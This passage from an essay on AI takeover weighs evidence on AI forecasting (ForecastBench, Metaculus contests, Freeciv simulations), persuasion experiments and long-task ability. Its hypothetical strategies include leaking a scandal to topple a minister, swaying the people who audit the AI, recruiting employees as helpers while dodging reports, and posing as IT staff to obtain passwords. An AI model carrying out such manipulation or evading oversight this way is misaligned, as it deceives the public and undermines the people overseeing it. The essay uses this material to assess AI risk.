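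The other favourite example is a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Scott Alexander reviews in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The study compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices work as forecasts. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for American football and 6% smaller for box-office takings, although the football model used only which team was playing at home and how often each team had been winning.

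Alexander thinks these numbers make the markets look worse than they were. Adding the teams' records to a model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and switching from the improved model to the market gained another 0.4, half as much. American football also has salary caps and a draft to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves forecasters little to find. The film model already included how many screens each film would open on and how many people were searching for it online.

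Reeves and colleagues anticipated the point about even matches. They looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, and the simple model's typical error was still only 13.5 points, against 13.0 for a prediction market. But this reasoning seems to me to be about football, and geopolitics is a different subject.

Alexander calculates that professional forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where most questions concern world events, beat a constant answer of 50% by 0.13 Brier points. The sports markets beat it by only 0.04. Geopolitics has therefore proved more predictable than football, and neither of the older studies tested geopolitics.

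### ForecastBench and its baseline from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. A new round of 500 questions opens every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example that asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties within about four months. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

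Several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. When the institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often show a gap at least that large by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

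Progress was faster than most people had expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many respondents doubted such a win would mean much. One respondent said that if enough systems enter, one of them will eventually beat the superforecasters by chance.

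Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its objections are serious. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that the human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. The AI systems have been answering newer questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two groups. The institute itself warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

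Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The lack of teamwork matters a lot here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, amount to looking up data. AI has an obvious advantage at that, but the advantage might not carry over to a political crisis with few precedents.

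Chance is now a less plausible explanation for the winning entries. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary results for dataset questions. Many of them probably use similar models, so they aren't 17 independent successes, but one lucky entry can't explain them all.

A newer human baseline would settle some of this. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results by early December. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports more recent human forecasts. On the day before the November elections, superforecasters' Brier score across 16 US Senate races was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, and a Republican win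 would have widened the gap.

The result suggests that good human forecasters can still add information to a market price. But no AI system took part, and the 16 races were held on the same day, so they don't count as 16 independent tests. Superforecasters were more confident than the market that the Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three did. One correct hunch about the national mood could explain much of the superforecasters' lead.

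### Whether anyone beats the market

ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question, so an AI system could do well by copying that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus checked how much entrants added to the market, using 423,396 forecasts on questions that had resolved by 11 August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the likelihood that some of the 527 tests would favor an entry by luck. Before the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did significantly better (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers both results worth reporting because other people had singled out these entrants before the analysis.

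The comparison was a little harsh on the entrants, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they saw was ten days older and slightly less accurate. But the models depended heavily on the price. ForecastBench ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without it. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

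These results don't show that people forecast better than AI, since the superforecasters' lead over the market did not hold up after the correction either. They do suggest that many AI systems were relying on other forecasters' judgement, which would be less help to an AI making secret plans, because no market would be betting on them. Good Judgment summarises a similar finding from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though there are only eight a year.

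### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky scores on the shared questions would not influence the choice. It then combined each group's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

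The teams' scores depend on how much probability each gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The bots would score about −20 if they gave that outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
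|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported that professionals significantly outperformed bots, with no sign that the bots were catching up. A year later, the professionals' lead had almost vanished. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. This doesn't prove that they were equal. In spring, the plausible range for the bots' true score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest advantage.

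The professionals' lead over the bots was clearer in individual rankings than in team scores. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining many bots also helped little. In summer, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because of its weaker bots.

A more public contest, the Metaculus Cup, has people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. Luck strongly influences who wins over fifty questions, so the team contests are better evidence.

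### Why parity doesn't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no contest shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained people. But steadily improving AI systems would have to pass through human level whether or not there was a ceiling just above it. If they stay there for years while AI keeps improving at other work, the critics will have good evidence that people were near the limit. If they pull clearly ahead, people were not near it, and the takeover argument will have some more support. Two seasons with a gap close to zero are not enough to show which is happening, and the change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784).

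Systems might also plateau because they rely on market prices and human commentary, which could limit them to the accuracy of the people who produced those sources even if better forecasts were possible. To attribute a plateau to irreducible error, critics would need to show that systems that forecast independently had plateaued too.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but changed his mind a year later. He reports that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages, are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. These faults can be corrected, so AI forecasters that matched top people despite them can probably still improve.

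The pattern of wins in the spring Metaculus contest supports the same conclusion. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If both teams had forecast as well as possible from the same information, they would have given the same probabilities, so at least one team was making avoidable mistakes. Those mistakes could be small. If one team gives 45% and the other 55%, averaging the two forecasts improves on the teams' average Brier score by only 0.0025.

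An AI that was no more accurate than a superforecaster could still forecast thousands of things that no human team had time to consider. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one of Preseen's forecasts, an AI worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The AI's opponents could buy the same service, but they would have to think of the right questions to ask.

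### How much room there might be at the top

Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters rather than levelling off near them. To estimate how far, Astral Codex Ten uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asks where the best possible AI would end up if its lead over people resembled some earlier advance:

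- If the lead were as large as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study, the AI would reach 56.
- If it were as large as the lead that Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, has over ordinary superforecasters, the AI would reach 65.
- If people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess, the AI would reach 85. Alexander puts the chess gap at about three pawns, or three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

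To illustrate these scores, Alexander imagines a prediction market where skilled forecasters put the chance of an event at 50%, and the event then happens. The three imaginary AIs would have given it average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%, respectively.

An AI whose forecasts averaged 54% for events that happened could have made much bolder individual forecasts. Suppose a well-calibrated AI looks at many questions that the market prices at 50%, and calls half of them 64% likely and the other half 36% likely. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the first half and 36% from the second. The AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. The table applies the same calculation to each estimate.

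| Estimate based on | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce it | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and markets | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Superforecasters and Samotsvety | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| People and perfect chess | 62% | About 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

Most of the market's error remains in every row, which fits the critics' view that much of politics is unpredictable. But even a small advantage could matter in a contest. If 11 independent decisions each looked like a coin toss to everyone else, and the AI could pick the right side 64% of the time, it would win a majority of them about 83% of the time. In the earlier example about rival companies, a 52% chance on each decision gave a 55% chance of winning the majority.

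The estimates are fragile, and Alexander admits that he guessed some of the inputs using rough arithmetic and help from AI. The estimate based on Samotsvety assumes the team scores 50, a figure that comes from its own account of its record. One of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic, which would lower the estimate from 65 to about 45. The chess comparison is even weaker. Chess has no hidden information and no luck, so the gap between people and perfect play is a poor guide to forecasting, where the dispute is over how much luck is involved.

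Alexander also expects the room for improvement to vary by question. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might predict whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but a close football match would remain nearly a coin toss. An AI planning a takeover could choose a plan that depended on more predictable events, and its score on a random mix of questions wouldn't reflect that.

### The forecasts that planning needs

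All of these contests test predictions of what will happen, but someone making a plan has to know how the outcome depends on what they do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes two kinds of forecast that ordinary contests mostly leave out. A conditional forecast gives the probability of Y if X turns out to be true, written P(Y | X). A causal forecast gives the probability of Y if somebody makes X true, written P(Y | do(X)).

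An event can predict an outcome without causing it. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be in trouble in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats and continue into the next year. Similarly, ministers who face scandals may resign more often because scandals tend to surface about ministers who have already lost their allies. If an AI leaked a scandal about a popular minister to force a resignation, the minister could well stay in office.

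A forecaster can make a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. The forecaster lists other things that could affect the outcome, such as the economy or a war, and compares cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method still fails if the list omits something important. Alexander knew of at least one company that had tried something like this, but he knew of no study of how well it works.

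AI seems to be weaker on conditional questions than at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that the models of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with the average intelligent person.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed, but a computer game can be rerun that way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. It runs a game between computer players up to turn 60, then gives the forecaster a written report on each civilisation. It copies the saved game and changes one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury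 or turning a government into a republic, then lets the altered game continue and scores the forecasts against what happens.

A larger study with the same title, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), replays each game 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random numbers. If a civilisation captures a rival's city in 300 of the replays, the chance of that event was about 30%. This solves the problem with real-world contests, because the researchers can measure the probability p and score only the error in the forecast f, which is (f − p)².

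The 24 models tested did badly at forecasting Freeciv games. In the conditional test, each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about the later game, and forecast again. The average error after learning the fact was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a baseline that ignored the fact and used only how often similar events happened in other games. No model beat the baseline. When the fact mattered appreciably, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount.

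The models were better at forecasting what an intervention would do in a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues asked them how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that gave complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations. An AI may therefore plan best where a reliable theory already exists, as in epidemics and much of engineering, and have more trouble with wars and diplomacy.

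Long-range forecasts were also poor. In Freeciv, the true value should exceed a model's 75th-percentile forecast at most a quarter of the time, but at 150 turns ahead it did so 55.8% of the time because the models underestimated growth. In a simulated city, they also overestimated the chance of rare events, giving average probabilities of 5% to 30% to events that happened in 1.5% of replays. A planner that made this error would waste effort guarding against unlikely disasters and rely too much on unlikely good outcomes.

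More capable models generally did better across these simulations. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), another study that uses Freeciv, claims in its subtitle that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Wars and conquests in the game can suddenly interrupt a steady trend, and the study explains that a model can go wrong by being too sure that the trend will last. Lee and colleagues cite the study's finding that at the longest horizons, about half of treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

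These tests probably understate what AI can do, since Lee and colleagues ran most models in the larger study at their lowest reasoning settings. The tests also provide almost no evidence about whether people would do better. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 Freeciv questions, and their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. An AI attempting a takeover would face people who were also trying to predict its moves, perhaps with the help of another copy of the same model.

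## Persuasion experiments

An AI that can't reliably predict its opponents might still be able to persuade some of them. Persuasion matters to the takeover argument because an AI without a body could get people to act for it. It might persuade an engineer to share a password or a stranger to rent a laboratory. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mention a less dramatic possibility, that an AI with the wrong goals could sway the people who audit it.

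### Two reasons to doubt that AI could manipulate people

An AI could try to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of their brain and sending whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos may rule this out, because the simulation could stop matching the real brain before it had finished reading a single message. For the same reason, an AI would probably struggle to find a picture or sentence that triggers one exact response.

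The AI would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave, as people do with one another. AI Impacts compares this to forecasting the weather beyond the prediction horizon, where historical averages beat a detailed model. An AI might find better rules of thumb than people have, but AI Impacts suspects the limit on their effectiveness is fairly low. It suggests comparing this guess with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but did not make the comparison itself.

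The other reason comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already near the limit in persuasion, as in forecasting. If they are right, an AI would have no special ability to talk its way past its supervisors.

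The condition about self-interest is important. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier set of tests in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success at these tasks is weak evidence that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

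Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

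To find good human opponents, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the positions that everyone would argue. The table shows how much each group raised agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

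| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best tournament players | £24 an hour, 3 hours' practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
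| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As above, plus 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament players and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped more than it appears from the last column, because the 4.6 and 4.1 come from different comparisons. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. But the improvement in the debaters' own scores was small enough to be due to chance.

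The AI's lead was large in practical terms. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to persuaders from the human groups. No individual human persuader did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

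### Speed, length and facts

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation between 13 group averages, so it doesn't prove that the claims changed people's minds. If they did, they didn't need to be true, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number did. Participants were also barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when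 more of its claims were false.

These results weaken the argument from chaos. AI Impacts may be right that nobody can simulate a particular person's brain, but the AI persuaded people better than experts did without attempting such a simulation. It relied on a regularity that holds across many people, much as a weather model can learn large-scale patterns without tracking every gust. In a conversation, each reply also shows the persuader which arguments are failing.

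These results are also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. In text conversations, slowness made the difference between human persuaders losing to the AI and tying with it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people to work in teams with simple tools, and these persuaders worked alone. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team with a good library of prepared paragraphs might have closed much of the gap.

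This advantage also can't grow indefinitely, because people can only read so fast. At 240 words a minute, an average message from the AI already takes more than a minute to read. To be more persuasive, a much more capable AI would have to choose better arguments, and the experiments don't show how much better those arguments could be.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. Fading is a serious problem for anyone trying to build a loyal following, but it matters less if the aim is to get someone to do one thing they can't undo, such as sharing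 a password.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation, but an AI with a secret aim would usually have to wait for an opportunity to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under this condition with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot much like the commercial ones. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of these had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

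Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a yes-or-no version of the policy question by about 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive scale based on three questions showed a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The lack of openings was not the only problem, because people whose earlier chats had suggested more openings saw more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. The covert messages were also short, typically with 54 words about basic income, while the AI wrote 212 in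 the open conversation.

Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could persuade its users more effectively only by making its efforts easier to detect. An AI with its own agenda would face the same trade-off.

This is good evidence against one takeover scenario, in which a popular chatbot quietly changes what a whole country thinks. The experiment could have understated the danger, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and opinions about handing power to machines might be harder to change.

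A takeover might need only a few people with the right access, though. Suppose an AI asks employees of various companies for help, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. After asking 300 people, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But if each person also had a 5% chance of reporting the request, the AI would have only a one-in-six chance of finding a helper before the first report. So whether this strategy works depends as much on how often people report the requests, and whether anyone takes the reports seriously, as on how persuasive the AI is.

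### People who ask for advice

People come to an AI adviser with decisions they want to discuss, so it doesn't need to look for a chance to persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an AI. For some participants, the AI argued for the wrong answer every time. These participants followed its advice 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

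Barak and Edelman's human chief executive would often lack such feedback, because it can take years to learn whether strategic advice was good. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Those participants did get feedback, and none of their AI advisers was wrong every time, so some of this trust was deserved. Still, a company that relied on AI for long-term decisions could hand over a lot of control without anyone trying to manipulate it.

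### When the persuaded person pays

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time if the persuader was an AI and 35.4% if it was a person.

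Each question had only two options, so some people would have chosen the wrong one without any persuasion. The gap of about ten points is therefore a better measure of the AI's advantage than the 45.7%. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now well out of date. However, its influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

Whether this counts against the prediction depends on what it means to act against one's own interest. The quiz takers lost money because they thought the wrong answer was right, and none of them knowingly gave up a reward to please a machine. If the prediction covers only knowing sacrifice, Liu and colleagues didn't test it. But that narrower prediction would also be less reassuring, because an AI could get a password by pretending to be from the IT department, and the employee would think sharing it was part of the job.

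Other studies with real consequences fall further short:

- In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI changed beliefs and small decisions about money more than one-sided information cards did, most clearly in finance and least in health. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, usually brought no more success than simply giving it a goal. There were no human persuaders to compare it with, and investing a bonus of about a dollar isn't self-harm.
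- In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. They rated AI advice as much more convincing than human advice, but neither kind clearly changed what they gave. The AI had no instructions to persuade, so this is mainly a warning against treating people's ratings of advice as a guide to what they will do.
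- *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that more than half of shoppers chose a book the chatbot was promoting even when they had been warned that it would promote some products. They also valued their choice against a dollar in cash at least as highly as people who had chosen without persuasion, so they may not have lost anything.
- *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave an AI a hidden incentive to recommend a harmful option, but the decisions belonged to a hypothetical person.

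Criminals provide the clearest evidence that people can persuade others to harm themselves. In romance-baiting scams, workers spend weeks befriending a victim online before drawing them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), and found that victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If this counts as part of the check that AI Impacts suggested, the limit on how far people can be manipulated isn't very low.

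Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with about ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners with about four (18%). The sample was tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training. Real scam gangs still leave the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, to their most experienced people.

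Scammers also have an advantage that an AI might lack. They contact huge numbers of people and quickly drop anyone who is poor, sceptical or slow to reply. An AI could do the same if it needed help from any one of ten thousand employees, but not if it needed a particular general's help.

### What a fair test would look like

Researchers can't ethically persuade people to ruin themselves, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. But they could give each participant £200 and explain that it is theirs to keep unless they take one specific action, such as revealing a code. Participants would agree beforehand that somebody may try to get the code during the next two months, without knowing who or when. Afterwards, the researchers could reimburse everyone who lost money.

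The AI should compete against trained human teams with search tools and prepared text, since those are the opponents Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Some persuaders would have to be honest about what people would lose by agreeing, while others could lie, so that the researchers can distinguish knowing sacrifice from deception. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand whether a win through patience alone counts, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit their prediction leaves unclear.

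The test should record how many people report the attempt as well as how many give in, because one report could expose a real plot. Some participants should also have their own AI assistant to check suspicious messages, as people resisting a takeover probably would. Liu and colleagues barred their quiz takers from using one.

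## Whether AI can carry out long plans in open-ended settings

Persuading people would be only one part of a takeover plan that might take months or years to carry out. Barak and Edelman think AI's advantages lie mainly in work that experts can judge as soon as it is finished. If they are right, experiments should show AI's lead over people shrinking as tasks get longer, involve more people and organisations with their own plans, and take longer to show whether a decision was good.

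A task can be long, give late feedback, or involve opponents who adapt, and these difficulties can occur separately. A 5,000-piece jigsaw takes a long time, but the person doing it finds out at once whether each piece fits. Planting an oak takes ten minutes, but nobody learns for decades whether it was the right spot. A hand of poker is short and the result comes quickly, but the other players adapt. A takeover would presumably combine all three difficulties, while most experiments test one or two.

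| Experiment | Duration | Delay before feedback | Opponents who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed software tasks | Up to about a working week for a person | Short, since agents can test their code | None |
| Freelance projects | Hours to days for a person | Until a judge sees the finished work | None |
| Turning proofs into computer-checked form | Weeks | Almost none | None |
| A simulated vending business | A simulated year | Simulated days or weeks | Dishonest suppliers |
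| The same business with AI rivals | A simulated year | Simulated days or weeks | Rival businesses |
| Real office shops | Weeks or months | Days | Customers looking for bargains |
| The board game Diplomacy | A few hours | Until the game ends, though the board shows progress | Six other players |

The prediction is about AI's lead over people, and people also do worse on longer tasks, so critics need to show more than that AI does worse on them.

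### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Barak and Edelman base part of their prediction on how rarely a system would reach the reward at the end of a long task during reinforcement learning. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a system would need about 23,000 full-length attempts, or 23 million steps, to finish a 1,000-step task once.

Checking and retrying greatly reduces the number of steps needed. If the system can check its work every 100 steps and repeat only those 100 when something has gone wrong, each stage succeeds 37% of the time and takes 2.7 attempts on average. All ten stages then take about 2,700 steps instead of 23 million. Software tests allow this kind of checking, and Barak and Edelman mention another case in a footnote. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test a design's strength before anyone builds it. A good early test replaces delayed feedback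 with quick feedback, but nobody has such a test for a ten-year foreign policy.

In contests, a system can also learn by playing against copies of itself. Every game has a winner, however long it lasts, so there is always a reward to learn from. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned mainly this way, with small extra rewards for progress such as collecting gold. Each game took about 20,000 steps. If every step had carried a 1% risk of a dead end, it would have survived a game about once in 10⁸⁷ attempts, so the risk per step in Dota must be far lower than in the example. But OpenAI could run thousands of games at once and restart them at will, which nobody can do with a real society.

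AI systems also learn a lot before they attempt any task. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while an AI might train on a trillion. At the worker's rate, that would take 500,000 years, though they say 5 million. They conclude that an AI will have many of its fundamental abilities before it starts a job. This early training weakens their argument about horizons, because the text includes histories of wars, companies and political campaigns. An AI can learn from other people's long plans without carrying them out, but it doesn't get feedback on its own mistakes that way.

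### How long a task AI can finish

The most direct test of Barak and Edelman's prediction supported it, but it is now two years old. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

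Wijk and Lin worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and is better known for measuring how long a task AI can finish. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to estimate the task length, in human time, at which the AI has a 50% chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

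In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, measured by how long tasks take a person, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. That is nearly a fiftyfold increase in 20 months, so if task length were the only obstacle, it would be shrinking rapidly.

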